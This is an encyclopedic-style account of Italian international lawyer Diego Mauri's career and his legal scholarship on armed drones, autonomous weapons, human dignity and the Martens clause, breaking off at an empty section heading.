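# Diego Mauri: an international lawyer's career and his work on autonomous weapons

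## Education and first work on drones and autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2018

Diego Mauri is an Italian international lawyer who studies autonomous weapons and other new military technologies. He earned a law degree in Milan and did doctoral studies in Palermo, then worked at the University of Florence as a postdoctoral researcher and adjunct professor from December 2018 to October 2022. He then moved to the University of Palermo, where, according to *Curriculum vitae di Diego Mauri*, he has been associate professor of international law since 17 October 2025.

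### Autonomous weapons, two bodies of law and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition of this kind, which the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome, quotes in a commentary. Under that definition, selecting covers searching for, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers neutralising, damaging or destroying it. An ordinary armed drone falls outside the definition because a remote operator watches the target and decides to fire.

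Mauri's early texts use the diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In the doctoral thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law*, Mauri (2019) described them as "robotic platforms that can perform critical functions" without further human intervention, and gave the selection and engagement of human targets as the typical case. The emphasis on people is Mauri's own, since the Red Cross wording also covers an attack on an empty tank.

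Two bodies of international law apply to such weapons. International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict fight, whoever started it. It lets soldiers kill enemy fighters, provided that they distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and do not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. International human rights law protects individuals against states, and outside armed conflict it governs police use of force. Under those rules, an officer may in principle kill only when nothing else will protect a life from an unlawful threat. The same missile strike can therefore be lawful under humanitarian law and an unlawful killing under human rights law. A lawyer must first settle whether an armed conflict exists, and much of Mauri's early argument about drones depends on that question.

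States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Istituto Affari Internazionali's *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* (2018), a note for the Italian parliament, divides the early talks into three meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and a more formal stage from 2017. The treaty's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegations, for the second stage. Mauri attended meetings in both stages.

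### Studies, internships and delegations

Mauri studied law at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan from October 2009, with an Erasmus year in Nice in 2013 and 2014. He defended his final dissertation on 12 January 2015 and graduated with top marks. The dissertation was about the principle of legality in international criminal law, the rule that nobody may be punished for an act that was not a crime when they did it. Pasquale De Sena supervised it, and later supervised Mauri's doctorate with Andrea Saccucci.

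In a longer curriculum vitae, Mauri (2024) lists an internship from May to July 2015 at the Geneva mission of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. On 1 November 2015 he began a doctorate in human rights at the University of Palermo. He returned to Geneva as a member of the Holy See's delegation to the CCW talks in April 2016, November 2017 and August 2018. In 2020 he published an article on the Holy See's arguments at the talks.

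Mauri went abroad twice as part of his work on drones. From May to July 2017 he was a legal trainee at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a Berlin organisation that litigates human rights cases. According to a biography from the Italian defence ministry, his project there was on Italy's involvement in American drone operations. From January to March 2018 he was a visiting scholar at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana under Mary Ellen O'Connell, who had written a study arguing that American drone killings in Pakistan were unlawful.

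### Sigonella

Mauri's earliest listed publication, a blog post of 12 May 2016, was about the Sigonella air base in Sicily. That February, the press had revealed that Italy was letting armed American drones take off from the base. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Sigonella base per droni Usa contro Isis in Libia*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, the government had quietly agreed to this a month earlier, after a year of negotiations. The permission covered only defensive missions to protect American special forces in Libya, though Washington also wanted offensive ones. The Italian news agency ANSA (2016) reported that Foreign Minister Paolo Gentiloni told reporters the defence minister would assess requests case by case and parliament did not need to be specifically informed.

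In *Droni a Sigonella*, Mauri (2016) examined the legal value of this agreement and its effects in international and Italian law, considering sovereignty, the Italian Constitution and international responsibility. Gentiloni's remark illustrates the constitutional issue, because Article 80 requires parliament to authorise the ratification of political treaties. The international issue is complicity, because a state that knowingly helps another state break international law is responsible for that help. The case-by-case procedure gives Italy a chance to refuse an unlawful mission, but it also makes it harder for Italy to plead ignorance of a mission it has approved.

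In September 2017 Mauri spoke in Milan on Italy's possible responsibility for drone operations from the Sigonella base. He discussed the base again in a 2018 article on the death of an Italian citizen.

### The killing of Giovanni Lo Porto

Militants linked to al-Qaeda kidnapped Giovanni Lo Porto, an aid worker, in Pakistan in January 2012. Three years later, a CIA drone strike destroyed the compound near the Afghan border where they were holding him. The strike killed Lo Porto, four militants and another hostage, the American Warren Weinstein. President Obama disclosed the deaths in April 2015 and took responsibility for them. Prosecutors in Rome asked in May 2017 to close their investigation. Lo Porto's family objected, and in March 2018 a judge ordered further inquiries.

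In *Omicidi mirati a mezzo drone* (2018), Carla Cucco and Mauri used the case to ask how Italian criminal law should treat such a killing. Cucco wrote the parts on the facts and on criminal intent. Mauri wrote the conclusion and the parts on international law and the chain of command.

Mauri began from the premise that the United States was not using force against Pakistan as a state, and set out three ways to classify its use of force inside Pakistan:

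- as part of an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, in which case humanitarian law applied;
- as law enforcement, in which case human rights law applied and Pakistan had to consent;
- as self-defence against any member or associate of al-Qaeda who still threatened the United States.

The United States justified the strike as self-defence. Mauri firmly rejected this, arguing that the American government had stretched the meaning of an "imminent" threat too far. In a Justice Department paper, it had claimed the power to kill even without reasonable certainty that the person was carrying out a specific attack, because it might not know of every plot. Mauri also denied that the United States and al-Qaeda were in an armed conflict in Pakistan in January 2015, which leaves the rules of law enforcement to govern the strike. On this reading, consent was also a problem, since Pakistan had announced in October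 2013 that it would no longer agree to any armed drone operation.

Mauri's claim that there was no armed conflict is the step most open to attack. He supported it with the Presidential Policy Guidance, a 2013 American document that sets rules for strikes "outside of areas of active hostilities". But that phrase is a category of American policy, and a government can hold that its war with al-Qaeda extends to the group's members in other countries while still adopting stricter rules for places away from the main fighting. This is roughly what the United States did. Mauri's conclusion may well be right, but it needs a fuller argument about how intense and organised the violence in Pakistan was. He also openly leaves aside the wider debate on the self-defence doctrine.

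Mauri had a stronger argument against the Rome prosecutors, who according to press reports had called the strike a "warlike anti-terrorism action". He considered this a contradiction in terms, because counter-terrorism is police work even when it involves military equipment, and the CIA is not part of the armed forces.

Mauri inferred from the Policy Guidance that senior officials and the president approve general operational plans, while the decision on a single strike normally stays inside the agency, probably in its counter-terrorism centre. He distinguished the people who monitor a target, those who authorise the strike and those who carry it out, down to the drone's operator. To keep the analysis manageable, he and Cucco assumed that the monitors only supply data and do not influence the decision. They conceded that in other settings someone who processes data badly could be criminally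 liable, at least for negligence. The assumption is a large one, and it is absent from Mauri's later work on autonomous weapons, where the processing of data produces the target.

Cucco's part covers the state of mind of those who authorise a strike and those who carry it out. Under Italian law, a person who clearly foresees a death and accepts it acts with a form of intent, while one who foresees it only vaguely is negligent. This distinction is hard to apply even in ordinary cases. Cucco argued that it must be applied separately to the official who authorises a strike and to the operator, because each has a different relation to the victim.

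### European responsibility for American strikes

An Italian prosecution mattered partly because other courts had offered little remedy. American federal judges had dismissed claims by victims' families, treating the choice to kill as a political decision that courts may not review. Pakistani judges had condemned the drone strikes, with little practical effect on the United States. Mauri therefore looked at the European states that help the United States carry out the strikes.

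In *On American Drone Strikes And (Possible) European Responsibilities*, published in the 2018 volume of the Italian Yearbook of International Law, Mauri (2019) observed that European states regularly give key assistance to targeted killings abroad. That assistance can amount to complicity under the general law of state responsibility. It is harder to bring under the European Convention on Human Rights, because Article 1 binds each state only towards people within its "jurisdiction". The European Court of Human Rights recognises two main forms of jurisdiction outside a state's own borders, spatial jurisdiction based on control over an area and personal jurisdiction based on control over an individual. Someone killed in Yemen by an American drone is under neither kind of Italian control, even if an Italian base made the strike possible, a result Mauri called a "troublesome legal vacuum".

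His remedy was a third model, based on "impact", under which a state has jurisdiction when its conduct at home affects people abroad. Other human rights systems already accept this model, and Mauri argued that the European Court does too, to a limited extent and without admitting it. In some cases the judges find jurisdiction because events abroad resulted from the state's conduct, and in others because they can attribute another state's conduct to it. He wanted the Court to recognise the model openly and apply it to complicity.

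The proposal fits the Sigonella problem well, since the authorisation takes place on Italian soil, but it is hard to limit. In *Banković*, a 2001 case about NATO's bombing of Belgrade, the Court refused to accept that a state's act brings anyone it harms, anywhere in the world, within that state's jurisdiction. Mauri acknowledged that the Court had largely ignored or even discarded the impact model. He argued for changing the law, building on hints in existing judgments, and a government defending the Sigonella agreement could still cite the Court's stated position.

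### The first Group of Governmental Experts

During this work on drones, the Geneva talks entered their formal stage. The Group of Governmental Experts first met from 13 to 17 November 2017 under Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, according to Diva International's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet* (2017). Mauri attended with the Holy See's delegation, which spoke on the opening day.

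Delegates disagreed about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and therefore about whether any exist yet, according to ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Some states had come to see the demand for a definition as a way to delay real debate. The Istituto Affari Internazionali reported that most countries wanted a binding treaty, while a handful, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to negotiate about weapons nobody had deployed. The institute thought that objection weak, because states had banned blinding laser weapons in advance under the same convention in 1995.

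The meeting ended without a working definition. According to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the delegations agreed in their report that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the talks should not hamper civilian research. They left the relationship between humans and machines for further study. Later that month, the treaty's members agreed that the group would meet twice in 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018).

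On 12 January 2018, Mauri (2018) published *LAWS... of Humanity?*, a "(critical)" account, according to its subtitle, of the group's first session, on SIDIBlog, the blog of the Italian Society of International Law. The title seems to pun on the "laws of humanity" in the original Martens clause, a treaty provision of 1899 that protects people in war where no specific rule applies. If so, it alludes to a question the delegations' report left open. Agreeing that humanitarian law applies to a weapon does not settle whether a machine may decide to kill a person at all. In the thesis a year later, Mauri treated this as the major question remaining even where a weapon meets every specific rule. The post was also an insider's commentary, since Mauri had sat in one of the delegations and the masthead that Gervasi (2020) reproduces in *Prime riflessioni* lists Mauri on the editorial committee of the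 blog's collected volumes and De Sena as their director.

### How the two subjects met

Mauri worked on drones and autonomous weapons during the same period. He attended the CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2016, a month before the Sigonella post came out. In November 2016 he gave a doctoral workshop paper, "Who (or What) is My Enemy?", on autonomous weapons in armed conflict. In September 2017 he spoke on Sigonella in Milan and, within the same week, on autonomous weapons at a meeting of doctoral students in San Ginesio. The programme for a January 2019 conference on Sigonella listed his research field as "drones and autonomous weapons" (University of Catania, 2019).

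In the introduction to his thesis, Mauri presented autonomous weapons as the conceptual step after drones. Drones let a state use force without exposing its own people, but, he wrote, they are "still loaded with human presence", and so with human slowness and error. Autonomous weapons are meant to remove that human presence too. Mauri described this reasoning with some irony and did not endorse it. He feared it would reduce the person under attack to an object, a tendency he already saw in drone campaigns.

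Mauri also traced the work to a question from De Sena, who lectured on human dignity at The Hague Academy of International Law in 2016. De Sena had once asked his doctoral students whether it was not strange that everyone now used the word "dignity" so often, and Mauri called this "the very beginning of the present work". He answered that people invoke dignity when it is dramatically at stake, and he thought autonomous weapons put it at stake. His internship at the Holy See's mission may have helped steer him towards the subject, but the only known link is timing. The internship ended in July 2015, and he began his doctorate that November.

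## The doctoral thesis of 2019 and the book of 2022

Mauri defended his doctoral thesis in Palermo on 8 March 2019. Its four chapters cover the technology, humanitarian law, human rights law and the idea of meaningful human control. In all of them, Mauri asks whether something would still be wrong with letting a machine decide to kill if it obeyed every rule on the use of force, perhaps better than soldiers and police officers do.

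According to Mauri, most supporters of a ban relied on the claim that machines cannot follow the rules. He called this the "technological objection" and expected it to fail, because engineers would eventually build machines that could. For much of the thesis he therefore sided with the weapons' defenders. He went through the rules in turn and concluded that none of them requires a human being to decide. The argument from human dignity then could not rely on doubts about the technology.

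### What autonomy means

Some definitions in use at the time sharply distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones. In 2011 the Red Cross gave a sentry gun that checks an intruder's voice against stored recordings as an example of an automated weapon, and reserved "autonomous" for a weapon that can learn or adapt to changing circumstances. Other writers treated autonomy as a scale. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed the best-known one, in which a level 5 machine acts if a person approves, a level 6 machine gives the person a limited time to object, and a level 7 machine acts first and informs the person afterwards.

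Mauri preferred the scale, as long as the machine's task was also considered. A landmine and a toaster both work without human intervention, but only the landmine raises a legal problem. His concern began with machines at level 7 or above that select and attack people. He described them as acting without consulting or reporting to their operators, which is slightly imprecise because a level 7 machine does report.

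Several existing weapons come close to this. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun work at about level 6, but they fire at incoming munitions, so Mauri did not count them as lethal autonomous weapons. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area and attacks radars that match a stored signature. Its operator chooses the kind of target without knowing which radar it will hit. Mauri expected the same with swarms of armed drones, where one person cannot follow dozens of machines and decides little more than when to launch them. He was also sceptical of a human veto, because the operator may have less than a second to use it and people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias.

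He added that a machine has only as much autonomy as people give it. If the law forbids people to hand over the decision to kill, the duty to keep that decision falls on them, however capable the machine is.

### Algorithmic target construction

Mauri used the term "algorithmic target construction" for the process that ends in a decision to use force against a person. He took the term from a 2017 briefing by Maya Brehm for the Geneva Academy. He modelled the process on the "signature strike", a drone attack on someone whose behaviour fits a pattern and whose name the attackers may never learn. He divided it into data collection, data processing and a decision based on category.

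Suppose a state sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a district where an armed group is active. The weapon collects video, faces, movements and telephone contacts. Its software has learned from earlier cases that men who visit a certain farm at night and travel in convoy are often fighters. One man fits the pattern, so the system classifies him as a fighter and fires. He may be a fighter or a vet. People chose the district, the data and the program, but no one selected this man as a target. In a signature strike, a person would still have decided whether to fire.

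Mauri called the machine's decision "categorical" in two senses. The program follows fixed steps, so it does not choose freely as a person does, and it reduces people to profiles. He compared the program to a spam filter, which can sort messages well without understanding any of them. He also warned that programs that learn from experience may reach results their operators cannot explain. He published a related article in the Italian law journal *Eurojus* in 2019.

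Sorting people into categories cannot be the whole objection, however, because humanitarian law also sorts them. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier because of the uniform, without knowing anything else about the person. Mauri came close to conceding this when he wrote that machines might do this sorting better than people. The objection is stronger in policing, where an officer must respond to what a particular person is doing.

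### The rules of armed conflict

Humanitarian law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, and Mauri found that autonomy alone breaches neither ban. He then turned to the rules on how armed forces carry out attacks.

The rule of distinction covers objects as well as people. A sensor can recognise a tank, but other objects become military because of how someone uses or plans to use them. Mauri cited the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, which Ethiopia bombed before it had produced any electricity. An arbitral commission accepted it as a military target because Eritrea intended its army to benefit from the power. A machine would have to infer such plans, recognise a surrender, and tell insurgents without uniforms from civilians. Mauri accepted that this was difficult, but said that the rule does not specify who must draw the distinction.

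Many lawyers doubt that a program could judge proportionality, since civilian lives and military advantage cannot be measured in a common unit. Mauri dismissed this objection as "smoke and mirrors". People have always made such judgments without a formula, and an international criminal tribunal has asked only whether a reasonably well-informed person could have expected excessive casualties. He thought a court could ask the same about a machine's decision.

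Amoroso (2025), an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, was more cautious in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law*. Amoroso split the proportionality judgment into three steps: estimating the civilian harm, valuing the military advantage and comparing the two. Only the estimate seemed fairly easy to automate, and armed forces already use software for it. Amoroso also held that AI could not yet judge targets whose status depends on context, such as a school that fighters use as a weapons depot.

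These doubts concern when and where a state could lawfully use an autonomous weapon, and they weaken as the systems improve. They do not defeat Mauri's main argument, which requires only that a machine could comply with the law. But he also predicted with confidence that such a machine would come, and he offered little evidence for this beyond the general direction of research.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Mauri favoured a device that lets a person abort the attack, but he doubted that anyone could use it in time at the speed of future combat, and thought that the machine might have to decide whether to abort. Some lawyers consider the device unnecessary, since nobody can call back a cruise missile either.

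### The right to life in police work

To test the stricter rules for police, Mauri imagined a gunman who has barricaded himself in a building and is shooting at passers-by. A machine would have to demand that he surrender and recognise if he did. It would have an advantage over an officer because it has no life of its own to protect, so it could let the gunman fire at it before firing back.

Mauri took a test for mistakes from European case law. In *Armani Da Silva*, a 2016 judgment about a Brazilian man whom London police had shot after mistaking him for a suicide bomber, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the officers had honestly believed that they needed to use force. Mauri proposed an equivalent for machines, in which an investigator reads the recorded data, works out why the system fired and compares the result with what a human officer would have done. This changes the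 test more than he acknowledged, because the Court examines what the person who fired believed, while Mauri's investigator would judge only whether the action looks reasonable afterwards.

The Court has also held that police training must instil respect for human life as a fundamental value. Mauri wrote that nobody can translate an understanding of that value into an algorithm. He nevertheless concluded that a state would meet its duty to train if the machine's program kept it within the limits that bind a human officer. He set aside the machine's lack of understanding in his analysis of police law, but later made it the centre of his argument from dignity.

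He was stricter about data. A weapon that looks for suspects must watch everyone in the area, and he thought this blanket collection would expose virtually all of them to a violation of privacy. The European Court already requires strict necessity for modern mass surveillance, and Mauri inferred that the conditions must be tighter still when the purpose is to find someone to shoot.

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, had offered a more direct argument for a ban in 2013. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life "arbitrarily", and Heyns argued that any killing decided by a machine is arbitrary. Mauri examined the drafting of the Covenant, where delegates chose the word because they could not agree on a list of exceptions. Human rights bodies have since applied it to killings that are unjust, unpredictable, disproportionate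 or unreasonable. Mauri found nothing in this practice that makes arbitrariness depend on whether a human being made the decision.

Instead, he took the word to imply a duty to explain. The authorities must be able to establish how and why the machine fired, and a killing that nobody can explain would be arbitrary. This could rule out some self-learning systems. Mauri found support in European data protection law, which gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone. But that law has exceptions, and he concluded that existing human rights law does not give people a right never to be targeted by an autonomous weapon.

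### Human dignity and "asymmetry in humanity"

That left human dignity, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights attributes to everyone without defining it. Mauri conceded that a precise definition is nearly impossible. Courts often use the idea to strengthen another right. In *Tyrer*, a 1978 case on the corporal punishment of a boy, the European Court criticised the authorities for treating him as an object in their power.

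Mauri made a similar argument that when an algorithm selects and kills someone, that person becomes a mere object of violence, because nobody who understands the gravity of the act has decided on it. He held that this violates the person's dignity, and in war also the principle of humanity, which he found in the Martens clause. He added that the proposition would gain legal force only when enough states and other actors accepted it. In 2019 he thought they had not yet done so.

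He called the relation between such a weapon and its victim "asymmetry in humanity". The idea comes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who contrasted wars between equal enemies with war from the air. Schmitt compared a person beneath a bomber to a mollusc beneath passing ships. Drones increased this asymmetry, and autonomous weapons would make it total, because a machine would decide that a human being should die. Mauri feared that states would have to strip their enemies of dignity before they could use such weapons on them, and he quoted Heyns's description of the weapons as "mechanized pesticide".

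Much of this seems to apply to older weapons too. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates does not consider the death of any particular person, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Mauri wanted human control over each single decision to use force. Artillery meets that demand if the decision is about the attack as a whole, but not if it is about each victim. It needs to be clear which is meant, because the second reading would rule out a good deal of lawful warfare.

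Mauri's argument from dignity is also in tension with another part of the thesis. Heyns had suggested that force by a machine is "inhuman" treatment by definition, since the machine is not human. Mauri found this far-fetched because the ban on inhuman treatment concerns what happens to the victim, not the nature of whoever inflicts it. Yet his argument from dignity depends on who or what makes the decision. He could answer that dignity is the wider concept, but his case would then rest on an idea whose content he admitted was unsettled.

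### The two jobs of meaningful human control

By 2019 many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagreed about how much control that means. Mauri gave this control two purposes. The first is to assign responsibility, so that someone answers for an unlawful attack. He considered the responsibility of individuals, companies and states, including state compensation. The second purpose is to preserve human deliberation, which matters even when the attack is lawful.

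The argument from dignity depends on a human deliberating before each killing. A state could solve much of the responsibility problem by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, but a human still would not decide on each killing.

Mauri described meaningful human control as an emerging notion with the "nascent status" of a general principle of international law. In his last chapter he considered whether it belongs to treaty law or custom, whether it is a general principle, and whether it might be a "programmatic" principle, which sets an aim for later law-making. If humanity and dignity already require human control over each use of force, autonomous weapons without it are already unlawful, and a treaty would only confirm the ban. He presented this as a hypothesis, and it is in tension with his second chapter, where he reported that almost everyone thought the weapons were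 not yet prohibited.

### Could autonomous weapons make war more humane?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines do not panic or lash out in anger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Mauri cited several times, argued that a machine need only perform as well as human fighters. If it performed better, a ban would lead to more deaths. It is also hard to see how a civilian gains dignity from being killed by a frightened soldier rather than a machine.

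In reply, Mauri distinguished between "humanity" as belonging to humankind and "humanity" as behaving humanely. A machine might behave humanely by causing less suffering, but it cannot belong to humankind or understand the gravity of killing. He argued that even if the machines did nothing wrong, their lack of moral agency might still make the killing unlawful. He saw the hope for a humane machine as pessimistic, because it assumes that people have behaved so badly that machines should replace them.

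This explains why better performance would not end the debate. It does not show that human deliberation is worth more than the lives a machine might save, which Mauri would need to show if the machine saved many lives. His position is easier to accept while it remains unproven that machines would save lives, but accepting it for that reason relies on the doubts about technology that he had set aside.

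### The book of 2022

Mauri (2022) took up the subject again in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Protection of the Human Person: An International Law Analysis*, which Edward Elgar published in May 2022. According to the publisher's abstract, Mauri asks whether states should regulate the weapons or ban them, and how far "human dignity" and "humanity" can provide legal guidance. He also offers, according to the abstract, "normative solutions" for the way people and machines work together.

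The book has 290 pages and six chapters. After an introduction and a survey of the debate, Mauri covers human rights law and then humanitarian law, reversing the thesis's order. The new order suits a title about protecting the human person. The title also no longer includes the word "lethal". The fifth chapter is on the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody could be held responsible for unlawful harm caused by an autonomous weapon. In the thesis, Mauri discussed responsibility under meaningful human control, which has no chapter of its own in the book.

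The title of the last chapter, "Building the bridge to the future", echoes an American colonel whom Mauri had quoted in the thesis as saying that the army was building that bridge while standing on it. These differences in arrangement and wording do not establish that Mauri had changed his mind about dignity or human control.

No independent review of the book appears to exist. In a note on how unmanageable the debate has become, Amoroso lists the book among ten monographs on autonomous weapons and international law published between 2020 and 2025, but does not discuss its arguments.

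## Research and teaching at the University of Florence, 2018 to 2022

Mauri joined the University of Florence in December 2018, three months before he defended his thesis in Palermo. He first held a postdoctoral fellowship on new technologies and international law, which ran until November 2019. His second fellowship, from March 2020 to October 2022, was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events, whether accidents or attacks. It covered states' international duties to prevent, prepare for and respond to such events, and how Italy had carried out those duties.

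He also taught at Florence as an adjunct professor. From October 2020 to October 2022 he gave a course on genocide and international crimes. Until October 2022 he taught international law in a master's programme on leadership and strategic analysis, which the university offered with the Italian Air Force's institute of military aeronautical sciences. The 2024 version of his curriculum vitae lists two separate fellowships and dates the teaching with the Air Force from December 2019, while the 2026 version lists one continuous fellowship and dates that teaching from 1 January 2019. Every February from 2019 to 2022 he lectured on drones or autonomous weapons at a defence college in Rome. In September 2022 he obtained the national qualification for associate professors.

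Much of his other writing in these years was about human rights in Italian courts. He published several pieces on *ergastolo ostativo*, a life sentence that normally rules out parole unless the prisoner cooperates with the authorities. He commented on *Viola v. Italy (No. 2)*, the 2019 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against this sentence, and on the Italian Constitutional Court's later decision to leave the reform to parliament. He also wrote about whether Italy must reopen final civil and administrative judgments after the European Court finds a violation. In a 2020 article, he returned to the "political question" doctrine, under which American judges had refused to review drone strikes, and compared opposing approaches in recent cases. His second fellowship led to a 2022 chapter on the use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in armed conflict.

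### A killing that breaks no rule

Mauri ended his thesis in March 2019 with the hypothesis that humanity and dignity might already require a human decision behind every use of force. A year later, he defended a firmer version of it in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Mauri, 2020), published in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*. In 2021 the article was joint winner of the Italian Society of International Law's prize for best original article.

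Mauri deliberately chose a test case that favours the weapons. An autonomous weapon attacks an enemy combatant and complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so nobody seems to have done anything wrong. The technological objection does not apply to such an attack, but the Holy See still opposes it. Mauri wrote that lawyers should worry about the "physiology" of the weapons as well as their "pathology", meaning they should examine what the weapons do when they work properly.

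He limited the argument to attacks on people and took his idea of control from a paper that the Holy See had submitted in April 2016. Under that paper, a person controls a machine only if three conditions hold:

- the person can at least call off the sortie;
- the operator knows every course of action open to the machine;
- the surroundings are "perfectly circumscribed and known".

A supervised weapon still fails this test if it acts too fast for the supervisor to react. A literal reading of the third condition would exclude nearly any weapon that chooses human targets in combat, because few battlefields are perfectly known.

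Mauri had been a member of the Holy See's delegation in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and he wrote in the article's acknowledgments that this had made it possible. He added that his opinions did not necessarily reflect the Holy See's. He also thanked O'Connell, whose theory of natural law he drew on, and the Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert, whose classification of autonomous machines he used. The article is best read as advocacy by someone close to the delegation, although he criticised some of the delegation's arguments.

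### What the Holy See argued from 2014 to 2019

At the first meeting of experts in May 2014, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, said that respect for international law was only the first requirement. He said decisions over life and death also call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". A soldier with an enemy in his sights may still decide not to shoot, but a machine will fire as long as its conditions for attack are met.

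Mauri thought this argument had moral force at most. No rule requires a soldier to spare a lawful target, so a machine breaks no rule by never sparing one.

A 2015 paper added prudence, the judgment that people gain by interpreting their experience. According to the Holy See, only human beings can depart from the letter of a rule to protect its spirit. This is closer to a legal argument, because it is about how people apply rules. It can also be used in favor of autonomous weapons, since soldiers who depart from the rules often do so to commit crimes, and supporters of these weapons count a machine's obedience as an advantage.

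In April 2016 the new representative, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, spoke mainly about the law on going to war. Mauri considered this irrelevant because that law does not address the use of force against a particular person. Jurkovič returned to that question in November 2017, at the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts. He argued that hiding the human agent undermines the foundation of law and the ethics of responsibility. He said that a machine cannot be a morally responsible agent, and that to a machine a person is only "a set of numbers among others". He also warned against giving robots legal personality.

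The Holy See began using the Martens clause in its statements in 2018. In April its delegation said that a machine might treat conduct as acceptable because no rule forbids it, even though morality and public conscience do. In August it named the clause and called it a "crucial regulating compass" for the talks. It is not known whether Mauri, as a delegate, helped write the August statement. In March 2019 the delegation combined these points, arguing that algorithms cannot grasp the values at stake in killing, so a human agent must understand the situation and answer for the act. It said the clause gives that demand a legal form.

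These statements rest on the Catholic teaching that God made every person in his own image and that a soldier must therefore treat even an enemy as another self. The Holy See had already linked humanitarian law to humanity and dignity in its declarations on the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions and on the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Other governments do not have to accept the theology, so Mauri looked for a legal argument they could accept.

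### The clause of 1899

The Martens clause began as a compromise at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates disagreed about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to treat them as irregulars whom the occupier could execute, while smaller states, which feared occupation, wanted them to have combatant status. The Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed a vague text that both sides could accept. It keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles of international law where the written rules are incomplete. These principles come from established usage, the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience".

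States have repeated the clause almost word for word in many later treaties, including the preamble to the CCW. Mauri read it to mean that, in the law of war, an act is not permitted merely because international law does not prohibit it. Lawyers disagree about what further legal effect it has.

On the narrowest reading, the Martens Clause creates no obligations of its own. Courts have used it to confirm a result that existing law already supported, to choose between interpretations, or to reject the inference that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. Many states took a narrow view in the 1990s, when the International Court of Justice considered the legality of nuclear weapons. Mauri objected that this makes half the clause redundant, because it already refers to established custom and the words about humanity and conscience must add something.

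Antonio Cassese, an Italian lawyer and the first president of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, proposed a middle position. A rule of customary law normally needs consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires that practice. Cassese argued that in the law of war the clause lowers the amount of practice needed and gives more weight to the belief. The tribunal took up this idea in its 2000 *Kupreškić* judgment, holding that humanitarian principles can become custom even where practice is "scant or inconsistent".

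Theodor Meron, another president of the same tribunal, was more sceptical. He warned against building "castles of sand" on the clause and held that humanity and conscience cannot by themselves make a weapon unlawful, except in extreme cases. Mauri replied that a source of law is either binding or not, and cannot be binding only in extreme cases. But a principle can always be binding and still decide very few cases. Mauri himself then restated Meron's view in this way, writing that humanity and conscience always have potential legal force but act directly only where treaties and custom leave a question open.

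He found this idea in a 1995 essay by the Italian lawyer Paolo Benvenuti, whose reading he preferred. For Benvenuti, the principles of humanity and the dictates of conscience are a "universal, and at the same time historically determined" foundation of all humanitarian law. They hold everywhere, but people have to work out what they require in each period. Mauri thought this reading could satisfy believers in natural law, who hold that some law exists without the consent of states, but would not allow anyone to disregard treaties and custom.

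### From the clause to a prohibition

Mauri's argument begins with the limits that the law of war has always put on killing the enemy. At first "humanity" meant reducing suffering, which led to bans on weapons that cause unnecessary injury. During the twentieth century it came to include human rights and dignity. Throughout this time a human being decided on each killing, so no rule was needed to require it. Mauri quoted the philosopher Peter Asaro, who called human control "assumed but never stated". The requirement has become apparent only now that machines could break the link between human deliberation and the use of force.

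Mauri concluded that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience already forbid the autonomous killing of people, even without a treaty. The killing in his test case is therefore unlawful, although the weapon obeyed every specific rule. He did not extend this conclusion to weapons that attack objects, such as incoming missiles, because the argument depends on the victim's humanity, but he allowed that the principles might one day cover those weapons too.

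The conclusion goes beyond the evidence he collected on what states believe. Brazil, Sri Lanka, Ecuador and others had invoked the clause or the principle of humanity in Geneva, but most did not separate law from morality and used the idea as a reason to make new law. Human Rights Watch did the same. The Red Cross described the clause as a link between ethics and law but did not say that it made the weapons illegal. This weakness matters most on Cassese's reading, which still requires a strong belief that the law already demands human control, because a government that asks for a new ban has not shown that it holds that belief.

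Mauri anticipated part of this difficulty. The Holy See was asking for a treaty, which would seem redundant if the clause already prohibited the weapons. He answered that states often write down existing rules for the sake of certainty, and that a clear text with many parties restrains governments better than an unwritten principle. His answer shows that the two positions are compatible, but it gives no evidence that states accept the unwritten prohibition.

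### The objections

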